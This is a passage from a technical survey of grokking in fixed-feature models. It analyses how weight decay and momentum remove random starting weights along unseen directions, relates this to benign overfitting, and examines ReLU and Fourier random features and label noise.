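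A bound from the interpolation literature comes much closer. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) splits Σ into a part with few directions and a remainder. For Gaussian features and noise-free labels, it bounds the final loss by ‖θ*‖² times the trace of the remainder, divided by n and multiplied by a factor that is at most four when n and the remainder's effective dimension are large enough. Without that factor, the bound is 0.005 for the example's spectrum.

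### Which targets survive

Which features the target depends on matters as much as the spectrum. If the features are the same as in the example but the target depends only on one weak feature, with weight 100, the correct answers are again about 0.71 or −0.71, and the zero function again has a loss of 0.5. The final model fits the training data but recovers only about 1 per cent of the target, so its loss stays at about 0.5 and it never generalises.

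Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, derive a formula that covers both cases. They study gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, from a zero start and without weight decay. Their methods come from statistical physics and give approximations that improve as the dataset grows. In the notation used here, the final model recovers on average the share

s/(s + κ)

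of the target along a direction in which Σ has eigenvalue s. The number κ is the same for all directions, and its value makes the shares add up to n. The total has to be n because the row space of Φ has n dimensions. Training examples thus provide a fixed budget, and the directions with large s take most of what they need first.

In the example, κ is 0.005. The strong feature, with s = 0.5, gets a share of 100/101, the same n/(n + 1) as before. Each weak feature gets 1/101. Bordelon and Pehlevan's formula gives a final loss of 0.00005, which agrees with the table.

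The unlearned share along a direction with eigenvalue s is κ/(s + κ). Multiplying this share by s and summing over all directions gives T = nκ, so κ = T/n. For grokking to end with a learned target, the unseen directions' total T must be large enough for the starting weights to spoil the predictions, which requires ν²T > c. T/n must therefore also be well below the target's own eigenvalue s, so that little of the target remains unlearned.

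For isotropic features with variance 1/m, κ is 1/n − 1/m. When m is much larger than n, κ is far above s = 1/m, so no target can meet the second requirement.

κ can also be read as the strength of a ridge penalty that the many weak features in effect place on the strong one, even without weight decay. In the example this penalty is 500 times as large as λ, so reducing λ further would barely change the final model, though it would lengthen the delay in proportion.

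### Effective rank and benign overfitting

Statisticians reached similar conditions from a different question: when can a model fit noisy labels exactly and still predict almost as well as possible? They call this benign overfitting. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answer it for the minimum-norm interpolator. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², the average excess loss of that interpolator is

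θ*ᵀBθ* + σ² tr(C).

B is Σ restricted to the unseen directions, so its trace is T. The height of the plateau and the final noise-free loss both depend on B. The random start is spread equally over all the unseen directions, so the plateau height depends on the whole trace, while the final loss comes only from the part of the target that lies in those directions. In the example, the plateau height is about 0.5 and the final noise-free loss is about 0.00005.

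The matrix C describes how fitted label noise spoils new predictions. To estimate its trace, Bartlett and colleagues order the eigenvalues of Σ from largest to smallest, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, and define two effective ranks of what remains after the first k:

rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)/sₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (sₖ₊₁ + sₖ₊₂ + …)²/(sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + …).

Both rₖ and Rₖ equal the number of remaining directions when the remaining eigenvalues are equal, and both are smaller when those eigenvalues are uneven. Let k* be the first k for which rₖ is at least a constant multiple of n. The noise term is of order σ²(k*/n + n/R), where R is evaluated at k*. Overfitting is benign only if k*/n, n/R and r₀/n are all small. The last of these controls how much of the target itself is lost.

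| Quantity | Isotropic, n = 100, m = 10,000 | One strong feature, same n and m |
|---|---|---|
| r₀/n | 100 | 0.02 |
| k*/n | 0 | 0.01 |
| n/R at k* | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The table assumes that the unspecified constant in the definition of k* is at most 100. Isotropic features absorb label noise very well but retain a target very poorly. With the strong feature, all three fractions are small.

The condition on r₀ is close to necessary, but only in the worst case. Bartlett and colleagues prove that when r₀ is too large compared with n, for any given length there is a target of that length that is learned badly. Their upper bound on the target term also contains ‖θ*‖², so a small r₀/n does not guarantee that the target on the weak feature, which has length 100, is learned well.

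Thousands of weak directions can absorb label noise with little harm, but random starting weights in the same directions ruin the predictions because they are much larger. In the example, each unit of squared length in the weak weights adds 0.00005 to the test error. Absorbing noise of variance 1 on 100 examples takes a squared length of about 200, which adds 0.01. The unseen starting weights have a squared length of about 9,900, which adds 0.495. Overfitting is therefore harmful in the first interpolator that gradient descent reaches, but benign if training starts at zero or once the starting weights have decayed.

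The example's arrangement of features is also typical of the later literature. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) divides the features into a small signal group that contains the target and a large group of weak features with equal variance. For the ordinary Euclidean norm, overfitting is benign when the signal group is much smaller than n, the weak variances add up to much less than n, and the number of weak features is much larger than n. In the example, n is 100, the signal group has 1 feature, and the 10,000 weak features have variances that add up to 0.5.

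Their paper also shows that the choice of norm matters. If one selects the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights, benign overfitting can fail for random-sign features. For suitable noise, the excess loss then grows at least like σ² ln n with constant probability. If one instead minimises the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights, with a fixed p above 1, Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting can be benign under suitable conditions. Weight decay penalises the squared length of the weights, which is the case p = 2.

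### Spectra that fall off gradually

Few feature maps have only two sizes of eigenvalue. Bartlett and colleagues find that benign overfitting is rare for a fixed spectrum with infinitely many directions. If the eigenvalues fall like 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), it occurs only for α = 1 and β > 1, just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Benign overfitting is much easier to obtain in a large but finite number of dimensions. The main eigenvalues can fall exponentially if the same small variance is added to every direction, provided that the number of directions is much larger than n and the sum of the added variances is much less than n but not exponentially small.

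These restrictions come mostly from label noise. With noise-free labels, only the target term remains, and for any fixed spectrum with a finite sum it vanishes as n grows. Fast eigenvalue decay then doesn't prevent the model from learning the target, but it reduces the error that the starting weights can cause. For the eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with n = 100 and m = 10,000, the formula for the shares gives T ≈ 0.024. At ν² = 1, the plateau would be only slightly more than twice the usual threshold of 0.01, compared with 50 times in the strong-feature example. A larger initialisation scale would raise it again.

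A gradual spectrum also slows the learning of the target itself. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that early in training, the error along a direction with eigenvalue s shrinks roughly like e^(−st), where t is gradient-flow time. When the eigenvalues fall as a power of their index, roughly the first n directions are eventually learnable, and the loss falls as a power of time until the limited data stop it. When the eigenvalues come in widely separated groups, learning proceeds in stages. For some standard kernels on D-dimensional inputs, learning the degree-k polynomial part of the target takes time and data of order Dᵏ. Until they are learned, the higher-degree parts act like label noise for the parts the model is currently learning.

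Such stages can delay good predictions even when all weights start at zero and there are no random weights to remove. A late improvement in a model with an uneven spectrum can therefore come from slow learning of some directions or slow removal of the starting weights, and varying λ helps to tell these apart. Halving a small λ doubles the time needed to remove the starting weights but hardly changes the time needed to learn a direction whose h is well above λ.

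## Momentum, and which unseen directions matter

The results so far assume plain gradient descent, but practitioners often add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Momentum changes how fast weight decay removes the random starting weights. In July 2026, Kim exactly solved gradient descent with momentum for models with fixed features, a squared loss and gradients computed on the whole training set. The solution also separates the unseen directions that affect new predictions from those that have no effect.

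### Active and inert directions

Suppose two hidden units in a random-feature network happen to have the same inner weights. Raising the outer weight of one and lowering that of the other by the same amount changes no output, for any input. The random starting weights in this direction also take a long time to decay, but they do no harm in the meantime. Kim therefore divides the space of weights into three perpendicular parts:

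- fitted directions, which change the training predictions;
- active unseen directions, which change predictions on new inputs but not on the training examples;
- inert directions, which change no predictions at all, except perhaps on inputs that have probability zero.

Only the active unseen directions can make the model predict badly long after it has fitted the data. Kim calls them the grokking subspace. If the training examples are independent draws from the population, every inert direction is also unseen with probability one, so the number of active unseen directions is the rank of Σ minus the rank of Φ.

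The division also rescues the lower bound of Xu and colleagues when an inert direction makes s_min zero. For a zero target, the same proof works if we replace s_min with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ, and m − n with the number of active unseen directions. (Neither paper gives this version.)

However, the division is binary, so a direction counts as active even if it adds only 10⁻¹² to the population loss, too little for any experiment to detect. The trace T, which sets the height of the plateau, is more informative because it weights each unseen direction by how much it adds to the population loss.

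### The recursion for an unseen weight

Kim analyses heavy-ball momentum, which keeps a velocity v alongside the weights. With U for the training loss plus the weight-decay penalty, one step is

v ← βv − η∇U(θ), then θ ← θ + v.

The momentum β lies between 0 and 1, and β = 0 gives plain gradient descent. The velocity is the difference between the last two weight vectors, so we can eliminate it:

θₜ₊₁ = (1 + β)θₜ − βθₜ₋₁ − η∇U(θₜ).

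Let q be the component of the weights along an unseen direction. The training loss has no slope there, so only the penalty contributes to the gradient:

qₜ₊₁ = (1 + β − ηλ)qₜ − βqₜ₋₁.

Trying qₜ = ρᵗ gives the quadratic equation

ρ² − (1 + β − ηλ)ρ + β = 0.

It has two roots, ρ₀ and ρ₁, whose product is β. When both are real, q is a sum of two terms that shrink by these factors at each step. The term with the smaller root ρ₁ soon disappears, and the larger root,

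ρ₀ = ½(1 + β − ηλ + √((1 + β − ηλ)² − 4β)),

sets the speed from then on. To see how large it is, substitute ρ₀ = 1 − x, which turns the equation into

x² − (1 − β + ηλ)x + ηλ = 0.

If ηλ is much smaller than (1 − β)², x is close to ηλ/(1 − β). The number of steps that q needs to shrink from q₀ to a small value a is therefore approximately

((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · ln(q₀/a).

For β = 0, the rate is ηλ. Momentum speeds up the decay because each pull toward zero continues to act in later steps. Its strengths over successive steps are 1, β, β² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, unseen weights therefore shrink ten times as fast as without momentum.

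The time scale 1/(ηλ) was known before the recent work on grokking. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay*, derived it without momentum for directions in which the loss is nearly flat. When they trained an image classifier for a number of passes through the data proportional to 1/λ, its test error kept falling as they lowered λ. When they instead used 200 passes for every λ, the best λ was about 0.0005.

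Kim also describes the mechanism in physical terms. Shifting the weights along an unseen direction leaves the training loss unchanged, so the shift is a symmetry. Without friction or weight decay, the velocity along that direction would be constant. With both, q moves like a mass on a weak spring in a thick liquid, with λ as the spring's stiffness. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) had already used broken symmetries to describe training with momentum and weight decay. In the image network VGG-16, it found 12,751 parameter combinations whose motion it could describe analytically.

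### Conditions on the settings

Training is stable when η(h + λ) is between 0 and 2(1 + β) for every eigenvalue h of G. The tutorial *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the same range for quadratic losses in general and notes that momentum can almost double the largest usable learning rate.

The two roots for an unseen direction are real and distinct only if

ηλ < (1 − √β)².

At β = 0.9 the limit is about 0.0026. Above it, the unseen weights oscillate around zero while shrinking by a factor of √β per step. Most fitted directions then shrink by the same factor, so training no longer has separate fast and slow phases. Very high momentum can therefore remove most of the delay.

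Kim's last condition is that η(h + λ) is at most (1 + √β)² for every fitted direction. Between this bound and the stability limit, the weights jump back and forth across the ridge solution and may converge very slowly. At β = 0.9, the condition excludes only the range from 3.797 to 3.8. When all these conditions hold, every fitted direction converges faster than the unseen ones.

### Decay inside the gradient or on the weights

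In the update above, the penalty is part of the gradient, so its pull accumulates in the velocity. One can instead leave the penalty out of the gradient and shrink the weights directly:

v ← βv − η∇Lₙ(θ), then θ ← θ + v − ηλθ.

Without momentum, direct decay and a penalty inside the gradient are identical. With momentum, direct decay adds nothing to the velocity along an unseen direction, and any initial velocity shrinks by a factor of β per step. Once that velocity has died out, the weights along the direction shrink by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, as in plain gradient descent. For the same η, λ and β, direct decay takes about 1/(1 − β) times as many steps as a penalty inside the gradient, or about ten times as many at β = 0.9.

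The following times are calculated for the earlier default setting with evenly spread features (η = 1, λ = 0.0001) and an initial velocity of zero.

| Momentum β | Where the decay acts | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 210 | 22,970 |
| 0.9 | Inside the gradient | 34 | 2,280 |
| 0.9 | On the weights | 34 | 22,970 |
| 0.9801 | Inside the gradient | 160 | 390 |

With direct decay, momentum makes the model fit six times as fast but doesn't make it generalise any sooner. The last row uses the value of β at which the two roots for the unseen directions coincide. *Why Momentum Really Works* shows that this is the best choice for a single direction, and here it makes the unseen weights shrink by about 1 per cent per step instead of 0.01 per cent. The model takes longer to fit than at β = 0.9, but most of the delay between fitting and generalising is gone.

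The factor of ten does not mean that a penalty inside the gradient is a better method. Setting both updates to rest shows that direct decay of strength λ converges to the ridge solution for a penalty of (1 − β)λ. The slower method is thus also using a weaker penalty. If we raise the direct decay to λ/(1 − β), the final model is the same and the speeds nearly agree: t₂ is about 2,300 in the example. (Kim compares only the speeds at equal λ.)

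Programs differ in how they apply weight decay. PyTorch's *SGD* adds λθ to the gradient before updating the velocity, so the velocity includes the penalty. Its dampening option scales down what enters the velocity, and setting it to β cancels the acceleration. The algorithm in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) applies the decay directly to the weights. It multiplies the decay by a schedule factor but not by the base learning rate, so changing the base learning rate doesn't affect how fast unseen weights shrink.

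### The late population loss

Kim's main theorem describes how the population loss approaches its final value. Once the fast terms have died out, the weights are θ_λ + ρ₀ᵗw, where θ_λ is the ridge solution and w is the slow part of the unseen starting weights. For a start at rest and weak decay, w is almost equal to θ⊥,₀. Inserting this into the population loss of a realisable target gives

L(θₜ) − L(θ_λ) ≈ Aρ₀ᵗ + Vρ₀²ᵗ,

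with A = 2(θ_λ − θ*)ᵀΣw and V = wᵀΣw. (Kim's coefficients are half as large, because Kim's population loss includes a factor of one half.) The theorem assumes that every fast factor is below ρ₀², so that the neglected terms disappear sooner than either of these two. The training loss contains neither term.

V, the loss due to the unseen weights alone, is never negative. A measures the slope of the population loss at the ridge solution in the direction of w, and it can have either sign. If A is negative, the population loss falls below its final value once ρ₀ᵗ is smaller than |A|/V and later rises back to it, so the last part of training makes the model worse.

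The earlier example with two features and true weights (2, 0) shows both possibilities. When training starts from (5, −1), A is −12 and V is 18, which explains why the population loss dips below its final value of 2 from about step 4,050 onward. Starting from (−1, 5) instead changes A to +12, and after fitting, the loss falls from about 32 to 2 without going below it. The training predictions are the same in both runs at every step.

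A is zero for every starting point if the population loss has no slope at θ_λ along any active unseen direction. Kim calls this the compatibility condition. For isotropic features, it holds exactly when θ* has no active unseen part. When the features are not isotropic and θ* lies entirely in the fitted directions, A is proportional to λ for small λ. The loss then follows the faster ρ₀²ᵗ term until it is very close to its final value.

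A target chosen independently of the training examples will usually have an unseen part, so the condition normally fails. Reversing the signs of all the unseen starting weights reverses the sign of A, and both starts are equally likely. The population loss therefore approaches its final value from below for half of all random starts.

The late rise matters mainly when a few directions account for most of the unseen weights' effect on predictions. If A is negative, the loss dips A²/(4V) below its final value, provided that it reaches its minimum after the fast phase. For isotropic features, small λ and k active unseen directions, the depth of this dip averages L(θ_λ)/k. With one such direction, as in the two-feature example, the loss falls to zero. With 900, as in the default setting, the dip is about 0.1 per cent of the final loss, too small to notice.

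### Checks in a solvable model

Kim first tested the theory in a synthetic model where every quantity has an exact formula. It has 60 features, which are linear combinations of 20 independent normal inputs, and eight training examples. This gives eight fitted directions, 12 active unseen directions and 40 inert ones. The main run used η = 0.05, λ = 0.002 and β = 0.95 for 10,000 steps.

The active and inert parts of the weights both shrank at 0.208 per cent per step, as the exact root predicts. The approximation ηλ/(1 − β) gives 0.200 per cent, which is noticeably less accurate even here. As the theorem predicts, the excess population loss fell at 0.417 per cent per step, twice the rate of the weights, when the target met the compatibility condition, and at 0.208 per cent when it did not.

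Across 36 combinations of η, λ and β, the measured rates differed from the exact root by less than 0.01 per cent. The number of steps until the active part had shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its size at step 1,000 was within 2.2 per cent of the prediction.

Three further tests changed something during or before training:

- In the rescaling test mentioned earlier, Kim multiplied the active unseen part of the weights at step 3,000 by factors from 0.03 to 30. The training predictions changed by at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Doubling the active part delayed its decay to a fixed size by about 332 steps, as predicted. The velocity had to be rescaled by the same factor, because changing the weights alone would have brought back the fast term.
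- Small shifts along an inert direction changed no predictions. Shifts along an active unseen direction changed only those on new inputs, and shifts along a fitted direction changed both.
- Moving the decay from the gradient to the weights slowed the decay by a factor of 20.8. The approximate formula gives 20.

Kim describes these runs as checks that the program's results match the algebra. They cannot show whether the same mechanism causes grokking in networks, where training also changes the features.

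### A network learning addition modulo 17

To study that question, Kim trained a two-layer network of width 128 on addition modulo 17. Its hidden units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The full table has 289 entries, of which 158 were available for training. The starting weights were five times the usual size, which encourages the network to memorise first. With η = 0.2, λ = 0.0003 and β = 0.9, training accuracy reached 100 per cent after about 400 steps. Test accuracy passed 50 per cent near step 7,000 and 90 per cent near step 10,500, about 26 times as many steps as the network took to fit the training data.

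Kim then repeated the run with 27 combinations of three learning rates, three decay strengths and three values of β, using the same training entries and starting weights each time. For the runs that reached 90 per cent test accuracy in time, Kim fitted a line to the logarithm of the arrival time against the logarithm of (1 − β)/(ηλ). Its slope was 1.01. A slope of 1 means that doubling (1 − β)/(ηλ) doubles the arrival time.

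The slope supports the momentum law but does not show what causes the delay. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* derives a time scale of 1/(ηλ) for networks that do learn features, as long as certain coefficients change slowly during the transition.

Two other measurements fit the theory less well. Late in the main run, the excess test loss fell by 0.045 per cent per step, while ρ₀ predicts 0.060 per cent. Kim counts this as agreement within 25 per cent, but the comparison uses the slower of the theorem's two rates, and the faster one is 0.12 per cent. Kim also tracked the active unseen part of the weights, which causes the delay in the fixed-feature theory. Using the directions computed at step 2,000, Kim found that this part shrank several times more slowly than the test loss, and takes the mismatch as a sign that the network's features were still changing.

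The slope of 1 may not hold for other networks either. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted 297 runs that grokked and found that the time to generalise varied as λ to the power −0.64 and η to the power −0.50. Halving λ would then multiply the wait by about 1.6 instead of 2. Both fits leave out runs that did not generalise, which can make the dependence on λ look weaker than it is. Kim's sweep also used only one random seed and one architecture.

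### What the mechanism does not explain

Kim lists four things the theory does not cover, in addition to grokking without weight decay and the learning of new features. One is the sudden jump in test accuracy, because predicting it from the loss requires knowing how close each answer is to changing from wrong to right.

The theory also gives no law for how the delay depends on the amount of data. The number of examples affects which directions are unseen and how good the ridge solution is, but it does not appear in ρ₀.

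When the features are fixed, training on small random batches does not affect weight decay in the unseen directions. The gradient from any batch is a combination of training feature vectors, so it has no component in an unseen direction, and the recursion for q stays exactly the same. Kim also excludes this kind of training and suggests that its noise could compete with weight decay in those directions, but this concern applies to networks whose features change.

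Adaptive optimisers such as Adam are an exception even with fixed features. They rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the step can have a component in the unseen directions. Training errors can then move the weights in these directions, where only decay would move them under heavy-ball momentum. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives a contraction rate of ηλ for stochastic gradient descent, but only a lower bound of ηλ for AdamW, a version of Adam that applies decay directly to the weights.

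## ReLU and Fourier random features, and noisy labels

Xu and colleagues also trained networks with a frozen layer of random ReLU or cosine units, and trained models on noisy labels. Their theorem does not cover most of these runs, because it assumes noise-free labels and a target that the features can express exactly. The models still fit the training data early and generalise better later.

### A frozen ReLU layer learning one neuron

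In the main run, the inputs have d = 100 dimensions and the network has 10,000 hidden ReLU units. The target is a single ReLU neuron, σ(w*·x), where w* has length 1. The inner weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance ν²/(dm) and stay fixed during training. The outer weights start as standard normal variables. The defaults are n = 100, λ = 0.00001, η = 1 and ν² = 1.

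Xu and colleagues again changed one setting at a time. Much as in the Gaussian runs, lower weight decay delayed generalisation, fewer examples sped up fitting, and extra width had little effect. Unlike in the Gaussian runs, a larger initialisation scale ν² did not noticeably lengthen the delay, but it widened the gap between training and population loss while the network was overfitting.

In the Gaussian runs, ν² was the variance of the trained weights, but here it sets the size of the frozen inner weights. Scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so doubling ν² doubles every eigenvalue of G. The network then fits faster and its untrained outputs are larger, even though the trained weights start at the same size.

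### The spectrum of random ReLU features

If z is a standard normal variable, the ReLU splits into a constant, a linear part and a remainder that is uncorrelated with both:

σ(z) = μ₀ + μ₁z + remainder,

with μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and μ₁ = 1/2. The remainder has an average square of μ⋆² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091.

When n, m and d are all large and of similar size, the remainders of different units behave like independent Gaussian noise, a property called Gaussian equivalence. In *The generalization error of random features regression*, Mei and Montanari (2019) found that a model with suitable Gaussian features has the same limiting test error as the nonlinear model. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) derives a similar equivalence by checking the covariance of the remainder and then invoking the general principle.

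Xu and colleagues do not state how they drew the inputs for the ReLU run. For standard normal inputs and the default settings, the population covariance Σ has roughly these eigenvalues:

| Part of the ReLU | Number of directions | Eigenvalue of Σ | Sum of the eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| Remainder | 9,899 | 0.000009 on average | 0.09 |

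This resembles the earlier example with one strong feature and many weak ones, but with an intermediate group of 100 directions.

The same decomposition applies to the training set. If X is the table of training inputs and J is the n-by-n matrix of ones, then

ΦΦᵀ ≈ ν²(μ₀²J + μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I).

After division by n, one eigenvalue of the ReLU model is about 0.16 and the other 99 lie between roughly 0.0009 and 0.011. The nonzero eigenvalues of the corresponding Gaussian model are all near 0.01. Some directions of the ReLU model therefore take about ten times as long to fit as those of the Gaussian model, but the component along even the slowest one shrinks about 90 times as fast as the components along the unseen directions.

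The term μ⋆²I acts as an extra ridge penalty, as the weak features did in the earlier example. Its strength, μ⋆²/n, is about 0.0009 here, or 90 times λ. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularisation.

### How much of the neuron the network learns

The target neuron has the same distribution as the network's own hidden units, apart from its length, and this links the plateau to the final loss in a very wide network. The random initial outer weights add T to the population loss after fitting, where T is again the trace of Σ over the unseen directions. The part of the target that the examples leave undetermined has mean square T/ν², averaged over the direction of w*. The initial weights therefore add ν² times as much to the loss as the undetermined part of the target does, which explains why a larger ν² widened the gap.

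Mei and Montanari's formula gives the final loss. They let m, n and d grow in fixed proportions, with λ held constant in their scaling, and prove that the test error of the ridge solution approaches

F₁²·B + (F⋆² + τ²)·V + F⋆².

F₁² and F⋆² are the variances of the linear and nonlinear parts of the target, and τ² is the variance of the label noise. B and V are explicit functions of m/d, n/d, λ and the activation function. The nonlinear part adds F⋆² to the error because the model cannot learn it, and it also disturbs the learning of the linear part exactly as label noise would.

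For the default run with very small λ, B ≈ 0.29 and V ≈ 0.44 at unlimited width. The target has F₁² = 0.25 and F⋆² = 0.091, so the final loss is about 0.20. Using the actual ratio m/d = 100 changes this by only 1 per cent. With standard normal inputs, the average population loss should start at 1.0 and reach about 0.4 after roughly 700 steps, when the network has fitted the data. It should then take a few hundred thousand steps to approach 0.20. For comparison, a function that always returns zero has a loss of 0.5.

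This model has learned something, unlike the one with isotropic features, but the late phase only halves the loss and the predictions are still not accurate. Rescaling the inputs would change the losses but not these ratios, as long as λ stays well below the fitted eigenvalues.

The final loss falls slowly with more data, from about 0.15 with 200 examples to about 0.10 with 1,000. It cannot fall below 0.091 while n is a fixed multiple of d. About 0.080 of this comes from the quadratic part of the ReLU, which takes on the order of d² = 10,000 examples to learn. Even with that many examples, the remaining 0.011 would exceed the threshold of 0.01 that Xu and colleagues use elsewhere.

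With 10,000 units, the network is also too narrow to approximate the target closely in 100 dimensions. Xu and colleagues argue that the run is close to the realisable case because a sufficiently wide network can approximate any target. However, exchanging the roles of features and examples in the formula for the learned shares gives a loss of about 0.02 even with the best possible outer weights.

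### Random Fourier features

Xu and colleagues also used cosine features,

φⱼ(x) = √(2/m) cos(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

with normal wⱼ and a random phase bⱼ between 0 and 2π. They took d = 10, m = 5,000, n = 100, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, and gave each entry of wⱼ variance 1. The target was a single cosine from the same distribution. They observed grokking only after careful tuning and do not explain why this was necessary.

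A likely reason is that the target resembles the features. If its average square is α², the final loss for very small λ averages α²T over random targets, while the plateau averages (ν² + α²)T, where ν² is again the variance of the trained starting weights. The loss can cross a threshold c late in training only if

α²T < c < (ν² + α²)T.

When the untrained outputs are as large as the target, the two limits differ by a factor of two. Larger starting weights widen the range between them.

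T depends strongly on how fast the cosines oscillate. For many features, φ(x)·φ(x′) is close to exp(−q‖x − x′‖²/2), where q is the variance of each entry of wⱼ. With standard normal inputs in 10 dimensions, the squared distance between two examples is typically about 20. At q = 1 the inner product is then about e⁻¹⁰, so an example has almost no effect on the predictions for other inputs. T is about 0.97 and the network learns almost nothing. At q = 0.1, T is about 0.13. At q = 0.01, it is about 0.0005, so with ν² = 1 the random start does too little harm to cause a visible delay. (Xu and colleagues do not give the input distribution for this run either, so these numbers only illustrate the sensitivity.)

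### Runs with noisy labels

Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ = 0.1 to the labels, using d = 50, m = 5,000, n = 100, η = 1 and λ = 0.00001. The model still grokked, and other noise levels changed the delay only slightly.

The theory predicts this because gradients never act on the unseen weights, whatever the labels are, so noise only changes the ridge solution. For isotropic Gaussian features with these values of n and m, fitting the noise adds about τ²n/(m − n) = 0.0002 to the final population loss, which delays t₂ by about 1,000 steps out of 229,000. For ReLU features with 50-dimensional inputs, Mei and Montanari's formula gives a larger addition, about 0.004.

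The training loss can fall below the usual threshold of 0.01 without the model fitting the noise, because the true function has a training loss of about τ²/2 = 0.005 on the noisy labels.

### Which part of the proof fails

Xu and colleagues do not say so, but two of the three parts of their proof still hold under label noise with small changes. The proof of early fitting requires only that some weight vector has zero training loss. If the training feature vectors are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolator of the noisy labels can replace θ*, provided that m and λ meet the theorem's conditions for its norm. The lower bound on t₂ follows from the slow decay of the unseen weights, which does not depend on the labels.

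The guarantee of good final predictions fails. It relied on the ridge solution θ_λ being no longer than θ*, which holds only because θ* has zero training loss. With noise, Lₙ(θ*) is about τ²/2, and the same comparison of penalised losses gives only

‖θ_λ‖² ≤ ‖θ*‖² + τ²/λ, approximately.

This bound grows without limit as λ goes to zero. For τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.00001, the extra term is 1,000. The proof then has to bound the gap between training and population loss over a much larger set of weight vectors.

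That gap is of order b² times the squared length limit, divided by √n. To keep the noise term below ε, λ must therefore be at least of order b²τ²/(ε√n). A long delay requires λ to be well below h_min, which is at most b²/n when all n training directions are independent. λ can meet both conditions only if the threshold ε is well above τ²√n. With 100 examples and τ = 0.1, ε must be well above 0.1, and this bound rises with more data.

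The argument is similar when the features cannot express the target. The target is then the best approximation θ̄·φ(x) plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the features. This remainder acts like label noise on the training set. The population loss cannot fall below the remainder's mean square, so no proof can guarantee an arbitrarily small loss.

Xu and colleagues conclude that an arbitrarily small λ may prevent generalisation entirely in these cases, and that a proof may need new tools. The model may still generalise even where the current proof fails. The nearly unregularised solution fits the noise, but the isotropic example shows that this can be almost harmless. The benign-overfitting conditions described earlier determine when fitting the noise does little harm.

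### The weight decay that predicts best

When noise does matter, the λ that gives the best final model can be too large for a long delay. Suppose that the target weights are independent with mean zero and variance α². Averaged over targets and noise, the direction uⱼ contributes

cⱼ(α²λ² + τ²hⱼ/n) / (hⱼ + λ)²

to the final population loss, where cⱼ = uⱼᵀΣuⱼ as before. The term with α² is the bias, which grows with λ because weight decay shrinks the fitted signal. The term with τ² is the variance, which falls as λ grows because weight decay also shrinks the fitted noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

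λ = τ²/(nα²)

for every fitted direction, whatever its eigenvalue. At this value, a fitted direction decays 1 + nhα²/τ² times as fast as an unseen one. A model tuned for its final predictions can therefore have well-separated phases only if the signal is strong compared with the noise.

For a random ReLU neuron learned by a very wide network, α² = 1/ν², so the best λ is ν²τ²/n. The values below are for the default ReLU setting with standard normal inputs and added label noise.

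| Noise τ | Best λ | Final loss as λ → 0 | Final loss at best λ | Slowest fitted rate ÷ unseen rate at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.203 | 0.203 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.312 | 0.258 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.641 | 0.301 | 1.1 |

At τ = 0.1 there is hardly any conflict, because self-induced regularisation already limits the damage from label noise, and a model trained with a very small λ predicts almost as well as one trained with the best λ. At τ = 1, a very small λ gives a long delay followed by a model that predicts worse than the zero function. The best λ gives a useful model, but the slowest fitted directions converge barely faster than the unseen weights decay.

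Mei and Montanari prove a general version of this trade-off for very wide networks. The best λ is zero when the signal-to-noise ratio F₁²/(F⋆² + τ²) exceeds a critical value, and positive when the ratio is lower. (Their formal proposition swaps these two cases, but the surrounding text states them correctly.) Their formula for the critical value simplifies to μ₁²/μ⋆², which is about 2.75 for ReLU regardless of the amount of data.

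A noise-free ReLU neuron has exactly this ratio, so any label noise makes a positive λ better. For a linear target with variance 1, a vanishing λ remains best until the noise variance reaches about 0.36. Below that noise level, the smallest λ gives both the longest delay and the best final model.

### How far the asymptotic theory goes toward a proof

Mei and Montanari's theorem allows noise and targets the model cannot express, but it describes only the ridge solution, not the path training takes to reach it. It also gives limits for infinitely large models, but no error bounds for a model of a given size. They take λ to zero only after d has gone to infinity, and leave open whether the order matters.

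*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) derives formulas for the training and test errors at every time under gradient flow, with weight decay, random initialisation and label noise. The target is linear, and the frozen layer can be nonlinear. The paper expresses both errors in terms of the eigenvalues of random matrices and reduces the calculation to ten algebraic equations plus integrals over the eigenvalues.

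One term in their test error is proportional to the squared length of the weights. In that term, the m − n zero eigenvalues contribute an amount proportional to

ν²(1 − n/m)e^(−2δt),

where ν² is the variance of the starting weights and δ is λn/m in their scaling. This is the slow decay of the unseen starting weights. With λ = 0.001 and ten times as many features as examples, it has a time constant of 5,000. The slowest fitted directions have one of about 12 for their ReLU settings.

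Bodin and Macris plotted the result and saw the test error fall in two steps, the second long after the training error had settled. They compared this to grokking, though they noted that the drop was less abrupt. They therefore had the essential curve, with label noise included, five years before the theorem of Xu and colleagues. Their derivation is not a complete proof, because it assumes that certain random quantities settle to fixed values as the model grows and that Gaussian equivalence applies to them. Simulations agree with the formulas.

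More recent work fills in other parts of the picture:

- Bordelon and Pehlevan show that the eigenvalues governing training do not determine the test loss of a random-feature model. Near m = n, the loss can rise and fall during training for reasons other than small eigenvalues that amplify label noise.
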